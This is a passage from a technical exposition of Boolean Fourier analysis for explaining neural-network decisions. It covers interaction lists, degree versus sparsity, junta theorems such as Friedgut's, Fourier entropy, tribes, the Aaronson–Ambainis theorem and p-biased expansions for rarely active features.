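| Degree 1, general bound | about 34,000 |
| Degree 2, general bound | about 137,000 |

### Multiplication as a matrix

A shorter proof covers a related class of functions, the ratios p/q of two polynomials of degree at most d, where q is never zero. A weighted average is such a ratio when its weights depend on the inputs. GPT-6 Pro found the proof, and Grebennikov (2026) checked and rewrote it in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*.

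We can write multiplication by f as a matrix whose rows and columns are the subsets of the inputs. The entry in row S and column T is the coefficient of f on the inputs that belong to exactly one of S and T, so each coefficient appears many times. The block with columns of order at most k and rows of order above k describes how multiplication by f turns low-order functions into high-order ones. The squares of its entries add up to at most its rank times M², where M is the largest absolute value of f, because multiplying by f can't increase a function's norm by more than a factor of M.

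The rank is small because many low-order functions stay low-order when multiplied by f. If h has degree at most k − d, then qh has degree at most k, and multiplying it by f gives ph, which also has degree at most k, so these functions qh contribute nothing to the block. The rank is therefore at most the number of sets with orders from k − d + 1 to k. Summing over all k counts each set at most d times, so the total after division by 2ⁿ is at most dM².

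What remains is to count how often each coefficient turns up in the blocks. After the same division, f̂(S)² appears with a multiplier of about √(|S|/2π), so

Σ √(|S|/2π) · f̂(S)² is at most about dM².

For outputs between −1 and 1, the weight at order k and above is then at most about 2.5d/√k, with no need for noise. The total influence is at most about 2.5d√n. (Grebennikov's constant is four times larger because the note uses the unhalved difference.)

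This argument proves a conjecture from *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) that is weaker than the Gotsman–Linial bound. The conjecture is about the yes/no function that is 1 where a polynomial p is nonzero and 0 where p is 0. For a tiny ε, the ratio p/(p + ε) approximates this function, because it is 0 where p is 0 and close to 1 everywhere else. The argument doesn't prove the Gotsman–Linial bound itself, because the sign of a polynomial generally isn't a low-degree ratio. According to Grebennikov, OpenAI's proof for signs uses roughly similar ideas, with several additional ingredients.

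### Listing the score and keeping the cutoff separate

In practice, it is better to list the interactions of the score and treat the cutoff as a separate, known step. For majority, the score has 101 terms, and taking its sign gives the exact decision. Listing the interactions of the decision itself takes 79 million terms to reach an R² of 0.80.

Leaving out the decision's high-order terms loses no information. By Chow's theorem, which Bun proves in a few lines, no other yes/no function has the same coefficients of orders 0 and 1 as a given linear threshold function. For a majority vote on n inputs, these n + 1 coefficients therefore determine the coefficients of all triples and larger sets. To prove the theorem, let ℓ be the linear score, f its sign and g any function with outputs ±1. At every setting f(x)ℓ(x) equals |ℓ(x)|, so g(x)ℓ(x) can't be larger, and it is smaller wherever g and f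 disagree. Because ℓ is linear, the averages of fℓ and gℓ depend only on ℓ and the coefficients of f and g of orders 0 and 1. If those coefficients match, the averages are equal, so g and f are the same function.

The choice of score also affects which interactions appear. Suppose a classifier gives even odds of "yes" when two inputs are off, and each input multiplies the odds by 9 when it is on. The probability of "yes" is 0.5 with neither on, 0.9 with one on and 0.988 with both on. This probability has a pair interaction of (0.988 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5)/4 = −0.078, because probabilities can't go above 1. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, has no interaction, since each input adds log 9. Geneticists have the same problem when the effects of mutations add up on a hidden scale and the measured trait is a curved function of that scale. For a classifier, the log-odds is usually the first score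 to try.

Using the score instead of the decision removes only the final cutoff. If earlier parts of the network compute yes/no decisions and the score adds them up, the score still contains their high-order terms. Each internal decision then needs its own score and list of interactions.

### Errors near the cutoff

A list that approximates the score well can still get decisions wrong when the score is close to the cutoff. Take a filter with the score

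s = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₁ + 2x₁x₂,

which blocks a message when s is positive. Suppose the list has all the single inputs but misses the pair. The variance of s is 101 + 4 = 105, so the list's R² is 101/105, or 0.96. The missing term is always +2 or −2 and the tally is always odd, so the list can only get the decision wrong when the tally is +1 or −1. That happens in 15.8% of settings, and in half of them the pair reverses the decision. The list therefore gets 7.9% of decisions wrong. As a prediction of the ±1 decision, its R² is only 0.68.

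In the example, the coefficients left off the list have a total size of 2, so the list's predicted score is off by at most 2. Its decision must therefore match the network's whenever the predicted score is 3 or more in either direction, which covers 84% of settings. The rest need more terms or a direct run of the network. Here, adding one pair makes the list exact.

When many small terms are missing, their total size is usually too large for this to work. One can instead pick a margin t. A decision can then be wrong only if the true score is within t of the cutoff or the list's error is at least t. The probability of an error that large is at most the average squared error divided by t². R² doesn't measure how often scores fall within t of the cutoff, so someone has to estimate that from the network's actual scores.

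If the score and the list's prediction behave like jointly normal variables and the cutoff is at the mean, the two-arrow picture gives the share of wrong decisions as arccos(√R²)/π, since the correlation between the two is √R². An R² of 0.99 leaves 3.2% of decisions wrong, and 0.999 leaves 1%. Reducing errors to one decision in a thousand requires an R² of about 0.99999.

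## Choosing a measure of simplicity: degree, sparsity or number of variables

A list of interactions is only practical if the function is simple, and a function can be simple in several ways. Its interactions may all have low order (low degree). It may have few interactions (low sparsity). Or it may depend on only a few of its inputs. A function that depends on at most k inputs is called a k-junta.

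Low degree, sparsity and dependence on few variables each save a different kind of work. Suppose a network has a thousand inputs. If its degree is at most 3, only the 166,667,501 sets of at most three inputs need to be checked for interactions, though every one of them might have a nonzero coefficient. If it has at most 100 nonzero coefficients, the list of them fits on a few pages, but they could belong to any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. If it depends on only ten inputs, an explanation of it can ignore the other 990. It therefore helps to know when one kind of simplicity guarantees another.

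### Few inputs, or a decision of low degree

A k-junta also has degree at most k and at most 2^k nonzero coefficients, because all its interactions are subsets of its k inputs. If a set S contains an input that doesn't affect f, flipping that input leaves f(x) unchanged but reverses the sign of x^S. The coefficient of S, which is the average of f(x) · x^S, is therefore zero. The AND of k inputs reaches both limits.

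Low degree guarantees much less when the output is a score. The average of n inputs has degree 1 but depends on all of them. Bun notes that specifying a general function of degree d takes on the order of n^d numbers.

Unlike the average, a yes/no function of degree 1 depends on only one input, which it either copies or reverses. If two inputs had nonzero coefficients a and b, their four settings would contribute a + b, a − b, −a + b and −a − b to the output. At least three of these numbers are different, so the function would have more than two possible outputs.

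Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that, in general, a yes/no function of degree d depends on at most d · 2^(d−1) inputs. *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) outlines the proof. The total influence is at most d, because the weights add up to 1 and no interaction has order above d. Every input that matters has influence at least 1/2^(d−1), so there can be at most d · 2^(d−1) of them.

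The lower limit on influence follows from the interactions that involve xᵢ. Half the change from flipping xᵢ is xᵢ times a sum of interactions among the other inputs, each of order at most d − 1. Let M be one of the largest sets in that sum. Fixing the inputs outside M doesn't change the coefficient of M, because the sum has no larger set that could add to it. So however those inputs are fixed, at least one setting of the inputs in M makes the sum nonzero. Since M has at most d − 1 members, flipping xᵢ changes the output in at least a fraction 1/2^(d−1) of all settings. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* gives this proof for any nonzero polynomial.

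Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks removed the factor d in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (2018), showing that a function of degree d has at most 6.614 · 2^d relevant inputs. Their proof gives each relevant input 2^(−r) points, where r is the order of the largest interaction it belongs to. Every relevant input gets at least 2^(−d) points, so the number of relevant inputs is at most 2^d times the total. A smallest set of inputs that touches every interaction of order d has at most 2d³ members. Fixing those inputs lowers the degree, and the total for the remaining inputs does not fall on average over the ways of fixing them. Going from degree d − 1 to degree d can therefore raise the largest possible total by at most 2d³/2^d. These increases sum to 52 over all degrees, which gives a limit of 52 · 2^d relevant inputs, and more careful counting lowers the constant.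 Valyuzhenich extends the method to inputs with more than two values in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (2026).

The best constant so far is 4.394, from Wellens's *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2022), and Valyuzhenich still cites it as the latest. Up to degree 8, though, the 1994 formula gives a smaller bound. At degree 3 it allows 12 inputs, while 4.394 · 2^d allows 35. The bound of 12 can be lowered by at most 2, because Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks constructed functions of degree d with 3 · 2^(d−1) − 2 relevant inputs, which is 10 at degree 3.

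### How many coefficients a decision can have

Low degree also limits the number of nonzero coefficients of a yes/no function. *KKL theorem for the influence of a set of variables* (2024) proves that every coefficient of a yes/no function of degree d is a multiple of 1/2^(d−1). This follows from the Möbius expansion. With outputs 0 and 1, its coefficients are sums and differences of outputs, so they are whole numbers. Substituting (1 + xᵢ)/2 for each zᵢ divides them by at most 2^d. Going back to outputs of ±1 doubles the result and subtracts 1, which leaves multiples of 1/2^(d−1).

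Each nonzero coefficient then has weight at least 1/4^(d−1). The weights add up to 1, so there are at most 4^(d−1) nonzero coefficients. At degree 2 the limit is four, and one function that reaches it is

(x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ − x₂x₄)/2.

This function equals x₁x₃ when inputs 3 and 4 agree and x₂x₃ when they differ. It depends on four inputs, the maximum under Nisan and Szegedy's theorem.

For a thousand inputs the contrast between scores and decisions is enormous. A score of degree 3 can have 166,667,501 nonzero coefficients, and a decision of degree 3 can have 16. Unfortunately, few decisions have low degree exactly. The majority of 101 votes comes from a score of degree 1, but the decision itself has degree 101. (Approximate versions exist for decisions with low total influence, and the next section covers them.)

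A function with few interactions can still have high degree and depend on many inputs. The parity of n inputs, for example, has a single interaction, of order n. If a function has s interactions, an invertible linear map can recode the inputs so that each interaction becomes a single new input or a product of new inputs. The function then depends on at most s new inputs, though each may be the parity of hundreds of old ones.

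A short list also means that no interaction in a yes/no function can be tiny. If there are s nonzero coefficients, with s at least 2, then all of them are multiples of 2/2^m, where m is log₂ s rounded down. *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials* (2015) attributes this result to Gopalan and colleagues. With 100 interactions, m is 6, so every nonzero coefficient is at least 1/32 in size. Estimating the coefficients to within 1/100 is therefore enough to distinguish the nonzero ones from zero.

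### The address function

The address function separates the measures in another way. It has a few address bits and many data bits, and it outputs whichever data bit the address picks out. With two address bits x₁ and x₂ there are four possible addresses, so there are four data bits and six inputs in all. Call the data bits y₁ to y₄. Then

f = [(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)y₁ + (1 + x₁)(1 − x₂)y₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 + x₂)y₃ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)y₄]/4.

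For any address, one of the four products equals 4 times its data bit and the others are 0. Multiplying out the first product gives

(y₁ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₁ + x₁x₂y₁)/4,

and the others give the same pattern with different signs. No two products share a term, because each contains a different data bit. So there are 16 nonzero coefficients, all of size 1/4, and the degree is 3. Sixteen is the most that a yes/no function of degree 3 can have.

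A quarter of the weight is on single inputs, half on pairs and a quarter on triples, so the total influence is 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. We get the same total by adding up how often flipping each input changes the output. Flipping a data bit changes the output only when the address selects that bit, which happens a quarter of the time. Flipping an address bit selects a different data bit, which changes the output half the time. With four data bits and two address bits, the sum is 4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 2.

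With a address bits, the function has a + 2^a inputs, degree a + 1 and 4^a nonzero coefficients.

| Function | Inputs it depends on | Degree | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n inputs | n | n | 1 |
| Average of n inputs | n | 1 | n |
| AND of k inputs | k | k | 2^k |
| Address, 2 address bits | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Address, 10 address bits | 1,034 | 11 | 1,048,576 |

With ten address bits, the list has more than a million entries of equal size. Reaching an R² of 0.9 requires nine tenths of them, even though the rule fits in one sentence. The same problem arises for any part of a network that uses some of its inputs to choose which other input to copy. A rule with cases would describe such a part better, because once the address is fixed, the function just copies one input.

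### Fourier entropy

Counting nonzero coefficients treats a coefficient of 0.9 and one of 0.0001 alike. Fourier entropy is a softer count. The weights of a yes/no function add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy,

H = Σ f̂(S)² · log₂(1/f̂(S)²).

If N interactions have equal weight, the entropy H is log₂ N, so 2^H serves as an effective number of interactions. Parity has entropy 0, and the address function with two address bits has entropy 4.

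A function with low entropy H can be approximated using a limited number of terms. If a set is drawn at random with probability equal to its weight, H is the average of log₂(1/weight). A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/ε times its average with probability at most ε, so sets with weight below 2^(−H/ε) hold at most ε of the total weight. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 2^(H/ε) sets can have weight 2^(−H/ε) or more. *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (Paraashar and Saurabh, 2026) states this bound as 2^O(H/ε), where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor.

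The guarantee is weak at ordinary accuracies. For entropy 4 and an error of a half, the upper bound is 256 terms. For an error of a tenth, it is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, although the address function needs only 15 of its 16 terms. The error is also a share of the total weight, including the constant term, which R² leaves out. The AND of ten inputs has an entropy of only 0.08 because the constant has nearly all the weight, but reaching a high R² takes most of its 1,023 other terms.

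### The entropy-influence conjecture

In 1996 Friedgut and Kalai conjectured that a single constant C satisfies

H ≤ C · I(f)

for every yes/no function, whatever its number of inputs. If few inputs could each change a decision on their own, its weight would then have to lie mostly on a limited number of interactions.

The restriction to yes/no functions matters here too. *Further Evidence Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (González, MacManus and Pereyra, 2026) gives a counterexample for scores, the sum of n inputs divided by √n. This score has total influence 1, but its entropy is log₂ n, which grows without limit as n increases.

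The constant C must be at least 4, because the address function has entropy 2a and total influence 1 + a/2. Constructions by Hod, which Paraashar and Saurabh cite, show that it must exceed 6.45.

Suppose again that a decision on a thousand inputs has a total influence of 2, and we accept an error of a tenth. Even with C as low as 6.45, the entropy argument gives a limit of 2¹²⁹ terms, or about 7 × 10³⁸. Taking every set up to order 20 means more than 10⁴¹ terms, so the conjecture would hardly help at this size. It would help more with more inputs, because its limit doesn't grow with their number. On a million inputs there are more than 10¹⁰¹ sets of order 20, and the limit would still be about 7 × 10³⁸.

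A related conjecture by Mansour concerns functions that are an OR of t ANDs, such as a filter that blocks a message if it matches any of t patterns. Such a function can have exponentially many nonzero coefficients, but Mansour conjectured that t^O(log(1/ε)) of them hold all but ε of the weight. For a fixed ε, this is a power of t. The total influence of these functions is at most a constant times log t. If the entropy-influence conjecture is true, their entropy is also at most a constant times log t, so t^O(1/ε) coefficients hold all but ε of the weight. This is also a power of t for a fixed ε, but the exponent grows faster as ε shrinks.

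Paraashar and Saurabh described both conjectures as open in November 2026. A month earlier, Shmalo (2026) had proved the entropy-influence inequality for every linear threshold function, with C below 8.937, in *Fourier Entropy of Threshold Functions and Their Compositions*. This doesn't guarantee a short list for a majority vote. With 101 voters, the total influence is about 8, so the theorem only limits the entropy to about 72.

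Shmalo also covers any yes/no function of m linear threshold functions, with a constant of 11.238 + 3.4 log₂ m. So if a network's first layer computes 1,000 yes/no values, each by comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and its final output is also yes or no, the network satisfies the inequality with a constant of about 45. The later layers can combine those values in any way.

*Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, 2019) came close to the conjectured bound for yes/no functions in general. Its bound on the entropy implies that 2^O(I log I) terms hold nearly all the weight of a function that isn't too lopsided, where I is the total influence. Friedgut's earlier work gave an exponent proportional to I², and the conjecture would make it proportional to I. If we set all the unspecified constants to 1, a total influence of 10 allows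 about a thousand terms under the conjecture, ten billion under the bound of Kelman and colleagues, and 10³⁰ under Friedgut's.

Han's bound from 2025, which Paraashar and Saurabh quote, limits the entropy to a constant times

I(f) + Σ Infᵢ(f) · log₂(1/Infᵢ(f)).

The second part is small when the influence comes from inputs that each have a sizeable share. If every relevant input has influence at least 1/1,000, the second part is at most 10 · I(f), and the conjectured inequality holds with a constant about 11 times Han's. The difficult decisions are those whose influence comes from many inputs that each have very little.

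## When a short list is guaranteed: junta theorems

An input with tiny influence matters little on its own, but ten thousand such inputs could matter a great deal together. Junta theorems give conditions under which they can't. If a function has low total influence, or little weight on high orders, then some function of only a few inputs comes close to it. In the previous section, a decision of degree d could depend on at most about 4.4 · 2^d inputs. Junta theorems cover functions that only come close to having low degree. (The name comes from politics. As Arora and Montgomery (2007), in *Fourier Analysis Continued*, explain, a function that copies one input is a dictatorship, and one that a few inputs control is a junta.)

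### One dominant input

A yes/no function with all its weight on single inputs must copy or reverse one of them. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that if a small weight δ lies elsewhere, the function still agrees with one input, or with its reverse, on all but a constant times δ of the settings. δ has to be small, since a majority vote over many inputs has 64% of its weight on single inputs and depends equally on all of them. With the constants in O'Donnell's proof, δ must be at most about 0.00006 to guarantee agreement on 90% of settings.

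Suppose instead we know only that the decision is balanced, meaning it is "yes" on half the settings. Its influences then add up to at least 1, so at least one of the n inputs has influence at least 1/n. In 1985 Ben-Or and Linial asked how well a voting rule could resist a bribed voter, and found a balanced rule in which no voter's influence exceeds a constant times (log n)/n. In 1988 Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that no balanced rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their method also gives a bound that doesn't depend on n. According to O'Donnell, a balanced decision with total influence I has an input with influence at least 9/(I² · 9^I). For I = 2, this is 1/36.

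### Hypercontractivity

The usual proofs of these theorems rely on hypercontractivity, an inequality that Bonami proved in 1970. Roughly, a function with only low-order interactions can't be close to zero almost everywhere and large on a few rare settings. Precisely, if f has degree at most k, then

the average of f⁴ ≤ 9^k · (the average of f²)².

The proof adds one input at a time. Write f = xₙd + e, where d and e don't involve xₙ. Averaging f⁴ over xₙ removes the odd powers and leaves d⁴ + 6d²e² + e⁴. Since d has degree at most k − 1, the inequality for fewer inputs applies to d with constant 9^(k−1) and to e with constant 9^k. Let D and E be the averages of d² and e². Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the middle term then bounds the average of f⁴ by 9^k · (D²/9 + 2DE + E²), which is at most 9^k · (D + E)², as required.

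A similar induction and one more standard inequality give the version that Friedgut's theorem needs. Let g be a function with values −1, 0 and 1 that is nonzero with probability q. Then

Σ ĝ(S)² / 3^|S| ≤ q^(3/2).

Without the division by 3^|S|, the sum would be q, by Parseval. The division therefore leaves at most a fraction √q of the weight, so a function that is rarely nonzero must have most of its weight on high orders. For example, the AND of ten inputs, with outputs 1 and 0, is nonzero at one setting in 1,024. By the inequality, the division must remove at least 97% of its weight, and it actually removes 98%.

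Friedgut, Kalai and Naor's theorem follows from the fourth-power version. Let ℓ be the order-1 part of a decision that has nearly all its weight at order 1. For most settings of the inputs, ℓ is close to +1 or −1, so ℓ² is close to 1. Because ℓ² has degree at most 2, rare settings can't account for most of its variance, so the variance must be small. That variance comes from the products f̂({i})f̂({j}) for pairs of inputs, and it can be small only if one coefficient dominates.

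### Friedgut's theorem

In 1998 Friedgut proved that any decision with total influence I agrees, on all but a fraction ε of settings, with a junta of at most 2^O(I/ε) inputs. O'Donnell's version of the proof starts by dropping the terms above order k = I/ε. The weight above order k is at most I/k, so the dropped terms have total weight at most ε.

Next, we keep the set J of inputs whose influence is at least some cutoff τ. The influences add up to I, so J has at most I/τ members.

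It remains to bound the weight on sets of order at most k that contain an input outside J. This weight is at most the sum of the influences outside J, because each such set counts towards at least one of them. But that sum is no help if a million inputs each have influence one millionth. Hypercontractivity gives a better bound. For an input i outside J, let g be half the change in f when xᵢ goes from −1 to +1. It is always −1, 0 or 1, it is nonzero with probability Infᵢ, and its interactions are the sets containing i with i taken out. Therefore

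Σ f̂(S)² / 3^(|S|−1) ≤ Infᵢ^(3/2) ≤ √τ · Infᵢ, summing over sets S that contain i.

We now sum this inequality over all the inputs outside J. The right side is at most √τ · I. On the left, the weight of each set we want to bound is multiplied by at least 1/3^k. The total weight of these sets is therefore at most 3^k · √τ · I, which equals ε if τ = ε²/(I² · 9^k).

The interactions of order at most k within J thus have all but 2ε of the weight. Taking the sign of the sum of all the terms within J gives a yes/no function. Wherever the sign is wrong, the sum is off by at least 1, so the sign is wrong on at most 2ε of the settings. O'Donnell improves this bound to ε with a better choice of junta.

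With this τ, J has at most I³ · 9^k/ε² members. For I = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound depends on where the weight ends:

| Order k with at most 0.1 of the weight above it | Inputs that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64,800 |
| 3 | 583,200 |
| 5 | 47 million |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 10²² |

Total influence alone guarantees only the last row. (A simpler cutoff in Arora and Montgomery's notes gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ for the same error.) No network has 10²² features, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee here. The guarantee is even weaker for rarely active features.

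Measuring the influences is much more useful. If the inputs outside some set J have influences that add up to 0.1, the simple bound already shows that the interactions within J have at least 0.9 of the weight. Friedgut's theorem covers the case where the small influences have a large sum.

### Tribes

Ben-Or and Linial's voting rule shows that the bound has to be exponential. The rule divides the voters into tribes of w members and outputs "yes" if at least one tribe votes "yes" unanimously. With tribes of ten, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely when there are 710 tribes, so the function has 7,100 inputs, one per voter. A voter can change the result only if the other nine members of the tribe vote "yes" and no other tribe votes "yes" unanimously. The probability of this is about 1/1,024, so the total influence is 6.9. Majority on 7,100 inputs has a total influence of 67.

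A balanced tribes function with total influence I has about I · e^I inputs, and it needs most of them. With 710 tribes, a rule that checks only 524 of them (5,240 inputs) is wrong on 10% of settings, and checking fewer tribes increases the error.

A small ε can also require many inputs. For example, we can add three more inputs to the tribes function and output "no" unless all three are on. The tribes then determine the output on only an eighth of the settings, so an error of 10% there is an error of 1/80 overall. Getting the error down to 1/80 still takes thousands of inputs, even though the total influence has fallen to 1.2.

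The tribes function is easy to describe as an OR of 710 ANDs. O'Donnell shows that for any OR of ANDs in which each AND has at most w inputs, some junta on (1/ε)^O(w) inputs approximates the function to within error ε, however many ANDs there are.

### Decisions with little weight on high orders

Bourgain proved a junta theorem that uses the tail above order k instead of total influence. *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube* (Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues, 2006) describes it alongside Friedgut's theorem. If the tail of a yes/no function is slightly smaller than √(ε/k), a junta on 2^O(k)/ε^O(1) inputs approximates the function with error ε. This condition can't be weakened much, because majority has a tail of 0.51/√k and isn't close to any small junta.

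Kindler and Safra proved a related theorem for very small tails. For a fixed k, a decision with a tail of δ agrees with some decision of degree at most k on all but a constant times δ of the settings. The exact bounds in the previous section then limit how many inputs the low-degree decision can depend on.

If the decision is the sign of a linear score, O'Donnell finds that about I² inputs are enough at a fixed error, up to powers of log I, rather than the exponential number that the general theorem allows. This is close to the best possible, since majority has I² proportional to n and needs a fixed share of its n inputs. The same holds for scores of any fixed degree. So a decision with a total influence of 10 might need a few hundred or a few thousand inputs if it comes from a low-degree score.

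### When the output is a probability

Friedgut's theorem fails for functions that can take any value in a range, such as a model's output probability, which lies between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 after rescaling. Dinur and colleagues give the example of a majority vote with noise. Suppose the counting machine misreads each ballot with probability 1/4, and let f be the expected result given the true ballots. With many voters, f has variance 0.161 and total influence 0.164, so the average order of its interactions is only 1.02. But every voter counts equally, so no small junta approximates f well. A list of the n single votes reproduces 99% of the variance, so f has a simple list, though it involves every input.

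Friedgut's proof fails here because flipping a ballot always changes f slightly, instead of rarely changing it a lot. *Theorems of KKL, Friedgut, and Talagrand via Random Restrictions and Log-Sobolev Inequality* restores the theorem by replacing the average squared change with the average absolute change. In the noisy vote, each change is around 1/√n. The squares add up to a constant, but the absolute changes add up to about √n, so the new theorem correctly allows many inputs.

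Low degree gives a better guarantee. Dinur and colleagues prove that a function of degree d with outputs from −1 to 1 is within an average squared error of ε of a junta on 2^O(d)/ε² inputs. The simplest case of their argument concerns single inputs. Fix a setting x and flip each input independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The average output is then

p(ρ) = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S) · x^S,

which is a polynomial in ρ of degree at most d. Because it is an average of outputs, it stays between −1 and 1 for every ρ from −1 to 1. By a classical fact about Chebyshev polynomials, the coefficient of ρ in such a polynomial can't exceed d. That coefficient is Σ f̂({i})xᵢ, and we can choose x so that every term is positive. The sizes of the order-1 coefficients therefore add up to at most d. If a thousand inputs have equal coefficients and the degree is 3, each coefficient is at most 0.003 and their total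 weight is below 1%. For larger sets, Dinur and colleagues fix some inputs at random, which turns many of those sets into single inputs.

Their theorem also covers functions with a tail smaller than exp(−O(k² log k)/ε), and they show that this limit is close to necessary. With k = 5, ε = 0.1 and all unspecified constants set to 1, a yes/no decision can have a tail of about 0.14 under Bourgain's theorem, but a probability can have a tail of only about 10⁻¹⁷⁵, which no experiment could confirm. A small measured tail is therefore good evidence that a decision depends on few inputs, but not that a probability does.

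The exponential dependence on d also disappears if we fix most of the inputs. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Random Restrictions of Bounded Low Degree Polynomials Are Juntas*, leaves each input free with probability about (log d)/d and sets the others at random. With high probability, the restricted function is close to a junta on d^O(1) inputs, because a set of d inputs keeps only about log d free members and so almost no weight remains above that order. An earlier version of the paper, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture Is True For Random Restrictions* (2024), shows that when the original function has degree d, the tail can be much larger than Dinur and colleagues' theorem allows. A junta on 2^O(k) inputs is then enough with k near log d, which gives 2^O(log d) = d^O(1) inputs.

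### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The junta theorem for bounded functions implies that some input has influence at least about 1/2^O(d), if the variance isn't small. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that the true bound is a power of 1/d. Turturean proved this in November 2026 with an AI research system that ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, and the proof has been formalised in the proof checker Lean. If f has degree at most d and outputs from −1 to 1, some input has influence at least

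0.0000795 · Var(f)^(5/2) / d⁶.

At degree 10 and variance 1/4, this bound is 2.5 × 10⁻¹², while an earlier bound that Turturean quotes gives around 10⁻²³. The influences always add up to at least the variance, so some input always has influence at least Var(f)/n. At degree 3 and variance 1/4, the new theorem improves on Var(f)/n only when there are more than 73 million inputs.

The proof uses fractional certificates. A fractional certificate at a setting x gives each input a weight, such that flipping any set of inputs changes the output by at most the set's total weight. The size of the certificate is the sum of all the weights. One example is the majority function on three inputs, with outputs 1 and 0. When all three inputs are on, changing the output takes two flips, so a weight of 1/2 for each input is enough and the size is 3/2. When the inputs split two to one, flipping either input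 in the majority changes the output, so each of those two needs a weight of 1 and the size is 2.

A low-degree function has small certificates. If we start from x and flip each input with probability t, the average output is a polynomial in t of degree at most d that stays between −1 and 1, so by Markov's inequality for polynomials its slope at t = 0 is at most 2d². This slope is the sum of the changes from single flips. Applying the argument separately to the inputs whose flips raise the output and those whose flips lower it shows that the absolute changes add up to at most 4d². A similar argument for flipping groups of inputs, together with linear programming duality, gives a certificate of size at most π²d² at every setting. Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved this with a better constant. Blanc and colleagues note that the rest of the proof doesn't use the degree.

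A yes/no function with small certificates has an influential input. The largest influence is at least 4 times the product of two averages of 1/(fractional certificate size) over all settings, one counting the "no" settings as 0 and the other counting the "yes" settings as 0. For the majority of three, both averages are 0.271, so the bound is 0.29, and the actual influence is 0.5. Turturean proves the inequality by taking a "yes" setting and a "no" setting and fixing the inputs on which they agree, which makes the two settings opposite corners of a smaller cube. A calculation with determinants shows that if many opposite pairs have small certificates, then many single flips change the output. Summing over all the smaller cubes gives the inequality.

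To return to the case where f is a probability, we can choose a threshold t and consider the decision "is f above t?". Dividing the weights at x by |f(x) − t| gives a certificate for this decision. Its total weight is large when f(x) is close to t, but such settings add little to an average of 1/(total weight). Turturean integrates over all thresholds. Blanc and colleagues choose one at random near the mean, which is simpler but weakens the bound to a constant times Var(f)⁸/d¹².

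### Explaining one case at a time

An influential input is a good one to look up. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a procedure based on this. It looks up the value of the most influential input, fixes that input, finds the most influential input of the function that remains, and continues until the output is nearly constant. Aaronson and Ambainis originally made the conjecture because they wanted to use this procedure to predict the behavior of quantum algorithms, whose probability of outputting "yes" is a low-degree polynomial in the bits they read.

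Each question fixes one input and removes it from every set that contains it, so the total influence falls by exactly that input's influence, on average over the two answers. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) uses this to bound the number of questions. Total influence starts at no more than d, so by Turturean's theorem, the average number of questions needed to bring the remaining variance down to v is at most about 12,600 · d⁷/v^(5/2), however many inputs there are. For degree 3 and a variance of 0.01, that is about 3 trillion, so the bound is interesting for how it grows rather than for its size.

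This procedure is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. A tree with at most q questions per branch has up to 2^q branches, and different branches can test different inputs. With q = 20, the tree can involve more than a million inputs, although any one case uses at most twenty of them.

The address function from the previous section, with ten address bits and 1,024 data bits, shows the difference. Its list of interactions has more than a million terms, but eleven questions always determine the output (ten for the address and one for the data bit). Any junta that is wrong on at most 10% of settings must still include at least 820 of the data bits. The saving is smaller for tribes. Checking the tribes in order, and leaving each at its first "no", takes about 1,000 questions on average, compared with 7,100 inputs.

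A function can therefore have a short explanation for every case and still need a long list overall. Each output of the address function can be explained completely by the values of eleven input bits, but after 1,000 random cases, about 38% of the data bits would still not have appeared in any explanation.

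## Correcting for features that are rarely active

The theorems so far average over fair-coin settings, in which each input is on half the time. Suppose a network has a thousand features, each on in 1% of contexts. A typical context then has about ten features on, while a typical fair-coin setting has about 500. Fewer than one fair-coin setting in 10²⁴⁰ has 30 or fewer features on. A list of interactions fitted to fair-coin settings is therefore fitted to inputs that the network never receives.

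The choice of distribution can determine whether a function varies enough to need explaining. The OR of 100 features is "yes" if at least one feature is on. If each feature is independently on half the time, the OR is "no" at only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰, so it is effectively constant. If each is on 1% of the time, the OR is "yes" in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of contexts.

### The p-biased expansion

Let zᵢ be 1 when feature i is on and 0 when it's off, and suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The p-biased expansion replaces each ±1 input with

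φᵢ = (zᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p)),

which has mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 1/2 this is the old ±1 input. At p = 0.01 it is 9.95 when the feature is on and −0.10 when it's off. If features differ in how often they are on, each φᵢ uses its own pᵢ.

Let φ^S be the product of the φᵢ in S. Products for different sets are uncorrelated, because the features are independent and each φᵢ has mean 0. So the expansion, the averaging formula for its coefficients and Parseval's identity still hold, with φ^S in place of x^S and averages over p-biased settings.

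A coefficient is also a rescaled difference. For a pair,

f̂({1,2}) = p(1 − p) × the average of [f(both on) − f(only 1 on) − f(only 2 on) + f(none on)],

where the average is over the other features. O'Donnell sets the general version as an exercise. At p = 1/2 the factor in front is the familiar 1/4. If the features are so rare that the others are usually all off, the average is close to the Möbius coefficient. The p-biased expansion therefore moves from the Fourier expansion towards a rescaled Möbius expansion as p falls. (With a thousand features at p = 0.01 it is still some way from the end, since about ten others are on.)

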